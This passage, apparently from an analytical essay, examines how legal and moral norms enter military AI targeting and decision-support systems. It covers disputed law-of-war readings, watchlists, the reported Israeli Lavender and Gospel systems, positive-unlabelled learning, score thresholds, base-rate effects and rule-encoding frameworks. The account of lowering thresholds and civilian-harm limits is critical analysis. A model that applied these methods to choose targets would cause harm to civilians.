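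### What a majority can justify

Surveys on AI weapons are less developed than surveys on war. Clancy, Bode and Zhu (2023) argue for a "cultural psychology" of weaponised AI, which would put the same questions to people in different countries and professions. They want researchers to study norms instead of values, because people who profess the same values often behave differently. Norms are rules about behaviour that a group enforces. One sample question asks whether people would prefer a program that is 75% accurate and can explain a quarter of its decisions, or one that is 95% accurate and can explain a twentieth. A follow-up asks whether their friends, family and coworkers would agree. The paper is a proposal and contains no results. Its method would help distinguish a rule that officers enforce on one another from a principle they recite, which the ICRC's questions cannot do.

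Even good data of this kind would need interpreting. The ICRC's overall figure of 59% against attacks in populated towns depends on how its pollsters combined the countries. The published results imply that the six countries in the second group carry about two-thirds of the weight. The figure would be 65% if each of the sixteen countries counted equally, and 78% if only people in the conflict-affected countries counted. None of these weightings is neutral, so a developer who trained a system on "what people think" would be choosing whose opinions count.

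Public opinion also affects policy, whether or not it should. *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use* (2025), from the Peace Research Center Prague, reports a survey experiment in which public support made British parliamentarians and American and British government employees more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country without them. So publishing evidence that a majority supports violating a norm can help weaken that norm. Sagan and Valentino, who had measured public support for nuclear use for years, wrote in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power* that they found it "deeply troubling" and wanted research on how to reduce it.

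Public support for a practice should not be treated as permission. The 70% of Nigerians who accepted torturing prisoners did not make torture lawful, and a prisoner's claim not to be tortured doesn't depend on what his captors' fellow citizens think. Majority opinion should count for more in deciding how much risk a country should ask of its own soldiers, since those citizens send the soldiers and bear some of the loss. It should count least when the harm falls on foreigners who had no say. Even then, surveys can show that a default which seems obvious in Washington looks outrageous in Sana'a, and they can expose a rule that the people who wrote it would never accept for themselves.

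Kremnitzer proposed that before approving an attack, planners should ask how many deaths among their own civilians they would consider acceptable if the enemy struck a target of similar value. An army that would call fifty civilian deaths in its own capital excessive would then have to explain why its software allows the same number in another country's capital.

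## Where do states that accept the same law read it differently?

A defence ministry that orders software to follow the law of war, hoping to avoid these moral disagreements, must still tell the supplier how it interprets that law. It must specify which treaties apply, since states have not all joined the same ones. It must also decide whether an armed group's accountant is a civilian, and whether its estimate of civilian harm from a strike that cuts the power to a hospital should include deaths there two weeks later. Two ministries that both intend to obey the law can answer these questions differently, and their systems will then need different settings.

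### Who has joined which treaty

Every member of the United Nations belongs to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which have 196 parties. They mostly protect people in an enemy's hands, such as prisoners and the wounded, and contain little about bombing. The detailed rules on attacks came in 1977 with Additional Protocol I, which had 175 parties as of June 2025, according to Wikiwand's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. Four of the nine states with nuclear weapons are therefore not parties, and as a treaty it did not bind the United States, Israel or Iran in their 2026 war.

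Ronald Reagan opposed ratifying Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions because, according to National Review, he feared it would in effect legitimise guerrilla warfare and terrorism. The treaty covers some wars of national liberation and, in certain situations, relaxes guerrillas' duty to distinguish themselves from civilians. Some states that did join attached conditions. Britain ratified in 1998 with statements of how it interpreted the text, and reserved a right to take limited reprisals if an enemy deliberately attacked its civilians. Russia is also a party, but in 2019 it withdrew its consent to inquiries by the treaty's fact-finding commission.

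States outside a treaty may still have to follow its rules as customary law, which develops when states generally act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. The United States accepts the core rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions as customary law. There is less agreement about other rules. In 2005 the ICRC published a list of 161 rules that it considered customary, and the US government objected that the ICRC had relied too much on manuals and official statements and too little on what armies do in battle.

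Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz’s Defense of Potential Law of War Violations*, written during the Iran war, explains that the United States does not accept as customary law the treaty's rule protecting things civilians need to survive, such as drinking-water plants. It does support the principle that nobody may starve civilians as a method of war. The United States also denies that attackers have a general duty of "constant care" to spare civilians. On reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make an enemy stop breaking the law, it recognises only the limits set by treaties it has joined. A force that accepted the rule on survival might have its software keep water plants off the target list altogether, while an American planner could see the same plant on the screen and would have to rely on the other rules to protect it.

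### How much doubt makes someone a civilian?

Additional Protocol I requires an attacker in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian, but it does not specify how much doubt is enough. When it ratified the protocol, Britain declared that the presumption applied only if substantial doubt remained after a commander had assessed the available information, and that it did not override the commander's duty to protect his own troops.

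In 2015, the Pentagon wrote in the first edition of its *Law of War Manual*, the main legal guide for American forces, that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists" under customary law. It reversed this position in an update on 31 July 2023, which its general counsel explained in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. Commanders now have a legal duty to presume that people and objects are civilian "unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives".

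Military lawyers disagreed about the change. Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) described the old position as longstanding and based on the view that a presumption was neither legally required nor operationally advisable. A post on Duke University's Lawfire blog, *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023), called the change a mistake that could endanger civilians as well as soldiers. One concern is that a rule protecting anyone unidentified rewards fighters who take off their uniforms. Lawfare pointed out that the effect of the new duty depends on how a commander may overcome the presumption.

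Under the presumption, a system should mark a man as a civilian if it has no data about him, instead of leaving the field blank. But the presumption doesn't specify how much doubt is enough for it to apply. If a model gives a man a 0.92 probability of being a fighter, one lawyer can argue that the available information indicates he is a target, and another that an eight per cent chance of killing a civilian is exactly the kind of doubt the rule covers.

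The manual was unchanged under the second Trump administration as of April 2026, according to another Lawfire post, *There may be legal basis for striking parts of Iran’s electrical grid* (2026). But Pentagon policy did change, and a supplier who checked only the manual would have missed it. Rose and Allam reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) that the US military had killed hundreds of noncombatants since the defence secretary gutted its programme for reducing civilian harm, and that the backlash might lead him to restore part of it. The timing does not prove that the cuts caused those deaths.

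### When a civilian becomes a target

Civilians lose their protection "for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. States agree on the clear cases. Just Security's *Expert Q&A* on the Iran war, which relies heavily on the US manual, lists guiding troops to a target and acting as a lookout as examples of direct participation. Ordinary factory work and political support don't qualify.

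States disagree about how long a civilian loses protection under the rule that he can be attacked only "for such time" as he takes a direct part in hostilities. Suppose a farmer plants bombs at night and works his fields by day. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation would protect him in the fields, unless he has in effect become a fighter in an organised group. The US manual rejects this "revolving door", in which a person who fights repeatedly regains protection after each attack. In a 2006 judgment on targeted killing, Israel's Supreme Court held that a person who joins an armed group and carries out a series of attacks remains a target between them, while someone who took part once and then gave it up does not. A targeting system needs an expiry date for each entry. The farmer's would expire at dawn under the ICRC guidance, once he has clearly stopped under the US manual, and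 somewhere in between under the Israeli judgment, depending on his history.

A related dispute concerns members of armed groups who do not fight. The ICRC counts as fighters only those with a "continuous combat function", so a group's recruiters and financiers usually remain civilians. The United States treats members of an organised armed group much like members of an army, whatever their job. Its lawyers fairly object that the ICRC's rule protects a militia's cook better than a soldier who cooks. But uniforms and a payroll help identify an army's members, while an analyst may have to infer that someone belongs to a militia from phone calls with its fighters, which a doctor or landlord might also have.

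In May 2019 American aircraft bombed more than sixty sites in western Afghanistan that the US military had identified as Taliban drug laboratories. The UN mission in the country verified thirty civilian deaths. US commanders replied that the people in the laboratories were Taliban combatants. The two sides disagreed about who had been there, but they also disagreed about the law, which more drone footage would not have settled. The UN held that drug workers were civilians and that the laboratories were not military objectives even if they earned money for the Taliban.

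### Objects that pay for a war

States also disagree about whether a force may attack something, such as the laboratories, because it earns money for the enemy. The US manual allows attacks on objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability", and gives oil refining and distribution as examples. The United States applied this view to Islamic State, bombing its oil trucks and, in January 2016, a building in Mosul where the group stored cash. Many other states and scholars require a closer link to military action. They would allow an attack on a tanker carrying fuel to the enemy's tanks, but not on one carrying oil for export, even if the enemy spends the profits on weapons.

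Lawfire's April 2026 post calls the American view controversial but correct, and argues that criticism has faded since Ukraine began attacking Russia's oil industry. Ukraine's attacks give that view less support than the post suggests. Refineries also supply the Russian army, so attacks on them are consistent with either reading. Attacks on export terminals are harder to justify without the American reading, but a state can attack a terminal without accepting that sources of revenue are lawful targets in general. Schmitt (2026) writes in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that civilian infrastructure must meet both parts of the usual test. It must contribute effectively to military action, and attacking it must offer a definite military advantage. A warehouse that sends drone parts to the front would be a lawful target under any reading.

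Even the wider reading might not cover the warehouse if it contributed only taxes. W. Casey Biggerstaff, an American military lawyer quoted by Just Security, argues that a war-sustaining object still needs a discernible causal link to enemy military action, and that adding to the enemy's general resources is not enough. This matters for Iran, where the Revolutionary Guard controls a large part of the economy. Michael Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, said the Guard's share was 40% to 50% when he defended Donald Trump's threat to destroy every power plant and bridge in the country. Just Security replied that the Guard's ownership alone does not make something a lawful target, since the Guard may also control universities.

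Under both of the competing readings, software has to assess each power plant separately and cannot treat all of them as lawful targets because some are. A plant that supplies an air-defence radar, for example, can be a lawful target. *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks*, published by Articles of War, recounts how the United States has often attacked energy networks on a large scale, in Iraq in 1991 and 2003, in the Kosovo war and against Islamic State. Former senior US military lawyers nevertheless argued in 2026 that attacking Iran's civilian infrastructure comprehensively would be clearly illegal. Using a model to recognise power plants in satellite images and add all of them to the target list would therefore break the law on both readings.

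### Human shields

States broadly agree that an enemy who hides behind civilians breaks the law, and that the attacker still has duties to those civilians. They disagree about how the civilians' deaths should count when judging whether an attack is proportionate. In the first edition of its manual, the Pentagon included human shields among the people whose deaths would not make an attack disproportionate. In December 2016 it changed its position to treat shields as generally civilians whom the proportionality rule protects (Defence Online, 2016). Britain's 2004 manual falls between these two positions. Shields still count, but the attacker may treat the defender's violation as a factor in the attacker's favour.

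The sharpest disagreement is about people who volunteer as human shields. Israel's Supreme Court held in 2006 that people whom a group forces to act as shields are victims and remain protected, but that those who do it freely, out of support for the group, take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC treats volunteers as civilians unless they physically get in the way, for instance by blocking advancing troops at a bridge. A crowd on a roof cannot stop a bomb, so the ICRC would count its members as civilians.

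Under the Israeli court's reading, a person's status depends on their motives. A drone can film a woman standing on a roof but can't record whether her neighbours threatened her. A force that accepts this reading would still have to decide how its software should classify her when her motives are unknown, which again raises the question of doubt.

### Deaths that come later

Bombing a power station can also kill people far away, because pumps stop, vaccines spoil and dialysis machines switch off. Under the US manual, planners must consider deaths that occur "very soon after the attack" because a connected hospital has lost power, but may ignore "remote harms". The manual does not define either phrase in hours or days.

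American lawyers disagree about which harms a planner must weigh. The Lawfire post uses these passages to argue that a planner may leave out remote harms. Just Security, citing the same manual, argues that planners must weigh any reasonably foreseeable harm, even if indirect, and may leave out only speculative effects and mere inconvenience. The ICRC also counts foreseeable indirect harm. In 2022 more than eighty states, including the United States, endorsed a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas that commits them to take foreseeable indirect effects into account. The declaration is not a treaty, and it doesn't say how far ahead a planner must look.

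A program that estimates deaths from the size of the blast and the number of people nearby will leave out hospital patients across town who die because the strike cut their power. It applies the narrowest reading of the law, although its designers may not have chosen that reading and may only have lacked a map of the electricity grid. Some naval lawyers would count even fewer deaths at sea. They hold that once a merchant ship becomes a lawful target, the attacker need not count the passengers aboard. The US manual rejects this for passenger ships.

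### One strike with thirteen possible counts

Suppose planners are considering a strike on an armed group's command post. They expect it to kill four fighters, two members of the group who only handle its money, three neighbours who have chosen to stand on the roof to deter the attack, and one unidentified person. The strike will also cut the power to a clinic, and the planners expect six patients there to die over the following weeks as a result. Everyone accepts these facts. The table applies four sources of law to them, each on a plain reading.

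| Expected deaths | ICRC | US manual, 2015 | US manual, current | Israeli Supreme Court, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 fighters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 financiers | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 voluntary shields | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 unidentified person | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 clinic patients | 6 | 0 | 0 | not decided |
| **Civilian deaths** | **12** | **0** | **4** | **3 or 9** |

The court held that giving money to an armed group is not direct participation, so the financiers count as civilians in its column. The unidentified person also counts there because the court called for careful verification in cases of doubt. That person scores 0 in the 2015 column because a planner had no duty to presume that the person was a civilian, although even then the Pentagon did not allow attacks based on mere speculation. If the six patients were going to die within hours, they would count under the current US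 manual, and its total would rise from 4 to 10.

A state can mix readings from different columns, because the disputes about financiers, shields, doubt and later deaths are separate. It can combine its answers in sixteen ways, and the resulting totals include every whole number from 0 to 12. The American total rose from 0 to 4 between 2015 and 2023 without any new treaty.

The same readings affect the other side of the proportionality test. A financier whom the law treats as a fighter no longer counts as a civilian loss and may count as part of the military advantage. The effect is greater when a force uses a fixed limit. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) discusses the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a number of expected civilian deaths that some forces use to decide who must approve a strike, and warns that AI decision support may turn proportionality into a calculation.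 If two armies both published a value of five, this strike would go to a higher officer in an army that follows the ICRC but not in one that follows the current US manual.

### UNIDIR's consultations in four regions

Most of these disputes come from American, Israeli and European texts, because those governments publish the most about how they read the law. *Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (Afina, 2025) gathers views from a wider range of countries. Afina's employer, the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, brought officials and scholars together in The Hague, Brasília, Pretoria and Singapore between November 2024 and February 2025. They worked through scenarios involving autonomous weapons and discussed what the law required before, during and after an attack.

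Participants in all four places agreed that the law of war matters and that states should review new weapons for legality early on. They were more comfortable discussing practical measures for obeying the law than trying to agree on its meaning. Old disagreements came up anyway, including the one about when civilians take a direct part in hostilities. States in the same region disagreed, and sometimes so did agencies of the same government, so a supplier could not draw a single African or Asian reading of the law from this study.

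Some states work out a national position and take it to regional and international meetings, while others start from a regional policy or international rules and adapt them at home. The same legal test can also give different results where local facts differ. The harm from destroying a bridge depends on whether people have another way across, so a model that learned the value of a bridge in a country with many would underestimate the harm in a country with few.

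The study is limited as evidence about decision support because it concerned autonomous weapons. The meetings were also confidential, so Afina could not report which state held which view, and none of the four took place in the Middle East or Eastern Europe, where much of the fighting was. UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026) announced a follow-up collection of realistic scenarios. Asking different governments to respond to the same scenarios, and publishing their answers by name, would reveal more than further general statements of support for the law.

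Goddard, a British naval lawyer, explains in *Understanding the Challenge of Legal Interoperability in Coalition Operations* (2017) that such differences persist among close allies because states may have different obligations, interpret the same obligation differently, or accept different amounts of legal risk. When two states carry out an attack together, each is judged under international law by its own obligations, so the attack can be lawful for one and unlawful for the other. Allies that share a system therefore have to manage these differences.

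### Human rights law abroad

Some participants in the UNIDIR meetings wanted human rights law to have a larger role, even ahead of the law of war in policy debates. The choice matters because the law of war allows soldiers to kill an enemy fighter in his sleep, while human rights law generally allows state agents to kill only when this is strictly necessary to protect life. Under human rights law, they would have to arrest the sleeping man if they could, and the state would have to investigate if they killed him. Participants generally accepted that in an armed conflict the more specific rules of the law of war take precedence. The harder cases are checkpoints, occupied towns and raids far from any battlefield.

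States disagree about whether their human rights duties apply to what their forces do abroad. The main global treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, protects people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States reads this as two conditions that must both be met, and so holds that the covenant does not cover someone its forces detain or shoot overseas. The UN committee that monitors the treaty reads it far more broadly, and said in 2018 that a state owes duties to anyone whose right to life its military activities affect directly and foreseeably.

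European governments have less freedom to choose, because the European Court of Human Rights can rule against them. In 2004 an Iraqi man, Azhar Sabah Jaloud, died when soldiers fired on a car that had driven through a checkpoint under Dutch command. The Netherlands argued that its troops were serving under British control. In 2014 the court held the Netherlands responsible, noting that it had kept full command of its soldiers and its own rules on the use of force. The court also found that the Netherlands had not investigated the death properly. In July 2025 the court went further and held that Russia's human rights duties had extended to its attacks in Ukraine, even during active fighting.

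If the Dutch and American armies both bought a system for checkpoints, the Dutch version would need to record what the software displayed and why each soldier fired, in enough detail for an independent investigator. American policy might call for the same records, but the American government doesn't accept that the covenant requires them.

### Whose list of terrorists?

Police, border and intelligence agencies face a similar problem with less law to guide them. States have not agreed on a general definition of terrorism in any treaty. UN members have been negotiating one since 2000, but the talks have stalled mainly over whether it should cover armed resistance to foreign occupation and the acts of states' own armies. A 1999 treaty on terrorist financing has a definition for its own purposes, based on violence against civilians meant to intimidate a population or coerce a government. That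 year the Organisation of the Islamic Conference adopted a convention that exempts armed struggle against foreign occupation. After the September 2001 attacks, the UN Security Council ordered every state to make terrorism a crime but did not define it, so governments wrote their own definitions.

States that accept the same law also list different groups as terrorists. The Security Council's lists cover al-Qaeda, Islamic State, the Taliban and people linked to them, but not Hamas or Hezbollah. The United States lists both. The European Union lists Hamas but only the military wing of Hezbollah, while Brazil follows the Security Council. An accountant at a Hezbollah charity in Beirut could therefore trigger an alert in American software but not in Brazilian software, while the result in European software could depend on whether the charity was considered part of the military wing.

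Lists also change for political reasons. In July 2025 the United States removed Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that had overthrown the Syrian government seven months earlier, from its list of foreign terrorist organisations, while the group was still on the UN list. A clerk who worked for the group would have stopped matching the US list but still matched the UN list, without doing anything different.

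When an agency trains a model on its government's watchlist, the model learns to find people who resemble those already listed. Anwar and Klonowska (2025) call this the "techno-legal co-production" of terrorist suspects, meaning that law and software together create the category. Klonowska (2026), in *Techno-legal tinkering in war*, a doctoral thesis on decision-support systems, cites the case of Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whom the US government had labelled a member of al-Qaeda. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden. Leaked slides showed that a US program had picked him out by searching phone records for the travel habits of al-Qaeda couriers, and that he already had a watchlist number. He denied belonging to any such group. Reporters who cover militants travel to many of the same places as couriers, so a model with only phone records and the government's list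 would have had little chance of telling them apart.

A terrorist listing lets a government freeze bank accounts and prosecute supporters. It does not make anyone a lawful target. That depends on whether there is an armed conflict and what the person does in it. In practice, a government can conflate the two. In 2025 the United States listed several Latin American drug cartels as terrorist organisations, and from September it began killing people on boats that it said were carrying drugs for such groups. The administration claimed to be in an armed conflict with them, which many specialists in the law of war rejected. If a targeting system imported the terrorist list and marked everyone on it as hostile, it would apply the administration's disputed legal claim to every boat it identified.

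## How do norms get into a system?

Importing a terrorist list puts a government's view of its enemies into software in one step, but most norms get in more gradually. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) divides the life of a military system into planning, design, development and deployment. At every stage, people make choices that affect whom the software will flag, often without seeing them as legal or moral choices. For example, an engineer who decides what a program should do with a blank field may be deciding how it treats everyone the army knows nothing about.

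The fullest public account of such choices concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli army reportedly used in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked 37,000 people as possible targets.

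The army rejects this account. In a statement to the Guardian, archived by the AI Incident Database as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

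That denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture from February 2023, in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that rates people by how similar they are to known militants. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. It is therefore fairly well established that a scoring tool exists. The evidence for how officers used it is mostly anonymous testimony. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, points out that outsiders cannot fully check such reports unless the army opens its systems to them.

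### What the software is for

In earlier wars, Abraham's sources said, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and intelligence staff checked each of a few dozen names by hand. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such bombing. Nobody could check tens of thousands of names by hand, so the army turned to software. On this account, the army needed Lavender because its policy had changed, and no improvement in the model could have corrected that policy.

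Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, describes political pressure on the army to strike more targets. About two days into the war, according to an Israeli newspaper, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. "I don't care about targets," Netanyahu said. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets.

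Ben Daniel concludes that Israel's leaders already intended mass killing, and that AI supplied the means and made the killing look like thousands of separate lawful decisions. The article is a polemic, and the cabinet exchange does not show what anyone told the engineers. But in a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200 had already complained that human analysts were a "bottleneck" who could not produce enough targets per day. If a team measures its software by the number of targets, a cautious version that returns few names will look like a failure. A team that used the same phone and satellite data to find families near a planned strike would measure success differently.

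### Categories, labels and training data

Designers next decide which categories the software can use. Human Rights Watch describes a second Israeli system, the Gospel, that lists buildings to attack. According to media reports, its categories include tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the army attacks to shock the public into pressuring Hamas. The law does not allow an attack on a civilian building for that purpose. A planner who sees the three categories in one menu might not realize that one differs legally from the others.

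People then label examples for the model to learn from. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers, whose job is to rescue people from rubble. A model that learns from these workers' phone records will also give high scores to other civilians who make similar calls. Another source asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who used to belong and has left, counts as an operative. States disagree about similar questions, as the disputes over financiers and part-time fighters show, but a training label can't record that disagreement.

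Developers usually train a model of this kind on confirmed examples of both groups, here fighters and civilians. The Unit 8200 lecture described a method called positive-unlabelled learning, which needs confirmed examples of only one group. It starts with people the army already believes to be militants, treats everyone else as unknown, and learns what distinguishes the first group. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), an interview with a lawyer and a computer scientist, says that Lavender applied this method to phone locations, payments, drone data and family ties. Nobody in such a training set counts as a confirmed civilian, although the law presumes that people are civilians.

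The method also requires a guess about how many fighters the army has not yet found. In a standard version, which the computer scientists Charles Elkan and Keith Noto published in 2008, the model first estimates *s*, the probability that a person with certain characteristics is on the list of known fighters. Dividing *s* by *c*, the share of all fighters who are on the list, gives the probability that the person is a fighter. Suppose *s* is 0.2 for a taxi driver. With the same phone records, his probability of being a fighter is 0.4 if analysts think the list covers half of all fighters, and 0.8 if they think it covers a quarter. The calculation also assumes that the known fighters are a random sample of all fighters, which is doubtful because an agency mostly knows about the people it chose to watch. Whether Lavender divided by an estimate of *c* is not public.

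The characteristics themselves can mislead. The Unit 8200 commander's book suggests raising a person's score for being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or for often changing phones or addresses. People who lose their homes in wartime also change phones and addresses often. Anna Rosalie Greipl, who co-wrote a 2024 argument against turning legal evaluations into formulas, gives another example in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025). Software that looks for threatening movement may flag a disabled civilian whose gait is missing from its training data. Its developers would have built in an assumption about how harmless people move, probably without noticing.

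### The threshold

Once the model has scored people, someone decides how high a score must be to put a person on the list. Under the rule that gave two equally well-informed forces different target lists, a force flags a person only when the probability *p* that the person is a fighter is greater than *W*/(*W* + *M*). Here *W* is the weight given to wrongly flagging a civilian, and *M* is the weight given to missing a fighter.

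The rule also works in reverse, so any threshold *t* implies a relative weight for the two errors, *W*/*M* = *t*/(1 − *t*). A force that lowers its threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 now treats a wrongly flagged civilian as four times as bad as a missed fighter, down from nine times, whether or not anyone thought about it that way.

A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days when too few people had a high enough score, "we attacked at a lower threshold". If that is true, and if the scores were anything like probabilities, the army gave less weight to a civilian's life whenever it ran short of targets, even though nobody had learned anything new about the people on the list.

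A model's high accuracy can also be misleading, because fighters are usually a small part of the population. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 people in a district are fighters, and that a model correctly flags 90% of the fighters but wrongly flags 10% of the civilians. It flags 45 fighters and 95 civilians. It has classified 900 of the 1,000 people correctly, yet about two-thirds of those it flags are civilians. An army that attacked everyone flagged would be acting as if killing a civilian were less than half as bad as missing a fighter. The table shows the same model's results in places with more or fewer fighters.

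| Fighters per 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flagged people who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

A supplier could test the model around a barracks, truthfully report that 90% of the people it flagged were fighters, and then sell it for use in a refugee camp, where that figure could be much lower.

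Abraham reports a figure of about 90% for Lavender too, from a check that staff made about two weeks into the war on several hundred of the people it had picked. The army then approved its lists for general use. The check measured the share in the table's last column, so it is more informative than a figure for overall accuracy. At that rate, 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been picked wrongly. But the figure applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample, and B. said that the numbers changed all the time. It also depends on what counted as right, which Abraham describes in one place as affiliation with Hamas and in another as membership of its military wing. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the trainers, they would have counted a rescue worker on the list as correctly picked.

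The limit on civilian deaths, which was set separately, may have mattered more than any of this. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The army replied that it assesses each strike individually, not by category. If the officers are right, the lower limit would have permitted up to 1,500 civilian deaths in a hundred strikes on junior suspects at home. With 90% accuracy, about ten of those suspects would have been wrongly identified, and a perfect model would have spared only those ten.

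### Writing the law as explicit rules

Some designers have tried to avoid hidden norms by writing the law into software as rules that anyone can read. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the best-known early design in the late 2000s with US Army funding. His "ethical governor" was a program between an armed robot's planning software and its weapon. Before each shot, it checked lists of prohibitions and obligations, and allowed the robot to fire only if the shot broke no prohibition and at least one obligation required it. It then looked for a weapon and aiming point that would keep civilian harm acceptable. In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because its rules put cemeteries off limits.

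Arkin hoped that such robots would behave better than frightened or angry soldiers. The governor remained a research prototype. It needed other software to recognise a cemetery or a man trying to surrender, and people to write the lists.

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, offer a more detailed legal framework. They designed it for autonomous weapons but note that a decision aid could use only some of its parts. Machine learning handles the changing battlefield, and explicit rules apply the law so that people can inspect the reasoning. Each possible decision, meaning a target together with a weapon and a way of delivering it, gets a value for military advantage, *MA*, and one for incidental harm to civilians, *IH*. The framework then applies three main tests:

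- If two targets offer a similar *MA*, choose the one with the lower *IH*.
- A decision is legal if *IH*/*MA* is no greater than a limit *p*, and illegal otherwise. (This *p* is a ratio, unlike the probability above.)
- Among the available ways of attacking, choose the one with the lowest *IH*/*MA*.

Kwik and colleagues say they encode only the legal requirements, which they consider universal, and leave ethical and political ones to each state. But no treaty gives a value for *p*. In the survey by Statman and colleagues, officers gave limits on civilian deaths in an attack on an enemy headquarters, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 30 to 200. If the headquarters has an *MA* of 100, those answers put *p* between 0.3 and 2. The value of *IH* isn't universal either, because states disagree about whether to count an accountant, a volunteer on a roof or a patient who dies two weeks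 later.

Even the form of a rule can decide the result. Suppose an air strike has an *MA* of 8 and an *IH* of 4, while a ground raid has an *MA* of 4 and an *IH* of 1. The third test selects the raid because its ratio of *IH* to *MA* is lower, at 0.25 compared with 0.5. Another designer might score civilian welfare as 10 minus *IH*, multiply that by *MA*, and choose the option with the highest product. The air strike would then score 48 and the raid 36. Both formulas are plausible ways to encode a duty to limit civilian harm while still achieving something, and an officer who saw only the recommendation could not tell which one the program used.

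The need to settle such details may be a reason to try to code the law. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, makes this case in the Lieber Institute's *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2022). She accepts that translating law directly into code is very difficult. In her proposal, lawyers and programmers identify the relevant rules and the facts those rules depend on, then train a model on past cases. The model predicts, for example, whether a person poses a security threat, and gives a confidence level. A military lawyer then applies the law.

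A programmer needs an entry for every field, even where government lawyers could leave a disagreement unresolved in a memo. Deeks thinks this may force officials to agree in advance about which body of law applies and which facts are relevant, and may let departments other than defence take part. It could also make past decisions easier to audit. Officials would have a lot to agree on, since the facts she lists for predicting whether someone is a threat include age, tribal relationships and past detentions. If an army once detained a man by mistake, a system that used past detentions would count that mistake as evidence against him. And if a contractor's engineers fill in the fields before any official looks, they will have chosen a reading of the law without the debate Deeks hopes for.

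### Fine-tuning and written instructions

A large language model picks up leanings from the text it first learned from, and its developer then adjusts it by fine-tuning. There is usually no single setting for how much a civilian's life counts. The developer may supply example answers for the model to imitate, or ask people to compare pairs of answers and train the model to produce more answers like the ones they prefer. If the developer tells those people to reward short, decisive plans, they may mark down answers that warn about a hospital, and the model will learn to leave the warnings out.

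Scale AI, an American data company, announced a military version of Meta's Llama model in 2024 and said that the model's training material included military doctrine and the law of war. Choosing the training documents also means choosing norms. For example, the 2015 and 2023 versions of the Pentagon's law of war manual contradict each other on the presumption of civilian status. A model trained on both could give either answer, depending on how someone worded the question.

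Whoever deploys the model can also give it written instructions with every request. They might ask it to rank plans by speed and chance of success, or add that it must estimate civilian deaths for each plan, including deaths from power outages. These instructions are easy to change and easier to inspect than training data, but they can leave a lot unsettled. A model told to reject plans with "excessive" civilian harm will apply whatever sense of "excessive" it learned in training. The legal standard is vague partly so that a commander can use judgement, but here the model's interpretation replaces the commander's.

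### What the user sees

Early in the Gaza war, Israeli officers showed journalists a map that divided the territory into 620 blocks and coloured each one by the share of its residents who had evacuated. Human Rights Watch warns that the kind of phone-mast data behind the map is unlikely to locate people precisely, and that Israel's cuts to Gaza's electricity made it less reliable because people could not charge their phones. Even when the data is right, the colours can mislead. If three-quarters of a block's 20,000 residents have fled, the block looks mostly empty, but 5,000 people are still there. A designer could instead print the number who remain, which would give the officer the same information with a very different emphasis.

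Klonowska, who interviewed military practitioners for her thesis, examines attempts to combine everything in a "single pane of glass" and to raise users' trust with confidence scores. A score of 87% looks like a measure of how safe it is to go ahead. If the score is a sound probability, it means the same as "thirteen of every hundred people like this are civilians", but that wording would probably make more officers stop.

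The time and checks an army requires are also part of the design. B. said he spent about twenty seconds on each of Lavender's junior targets, mainly to make sure the target was a man, because Hamas's military wing has no women. This check could not catch a misidentified man. The army says its rules require much more. If both accounts are true, the army's practice differed from its written rules, and only the practice affected who died.

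### Updates

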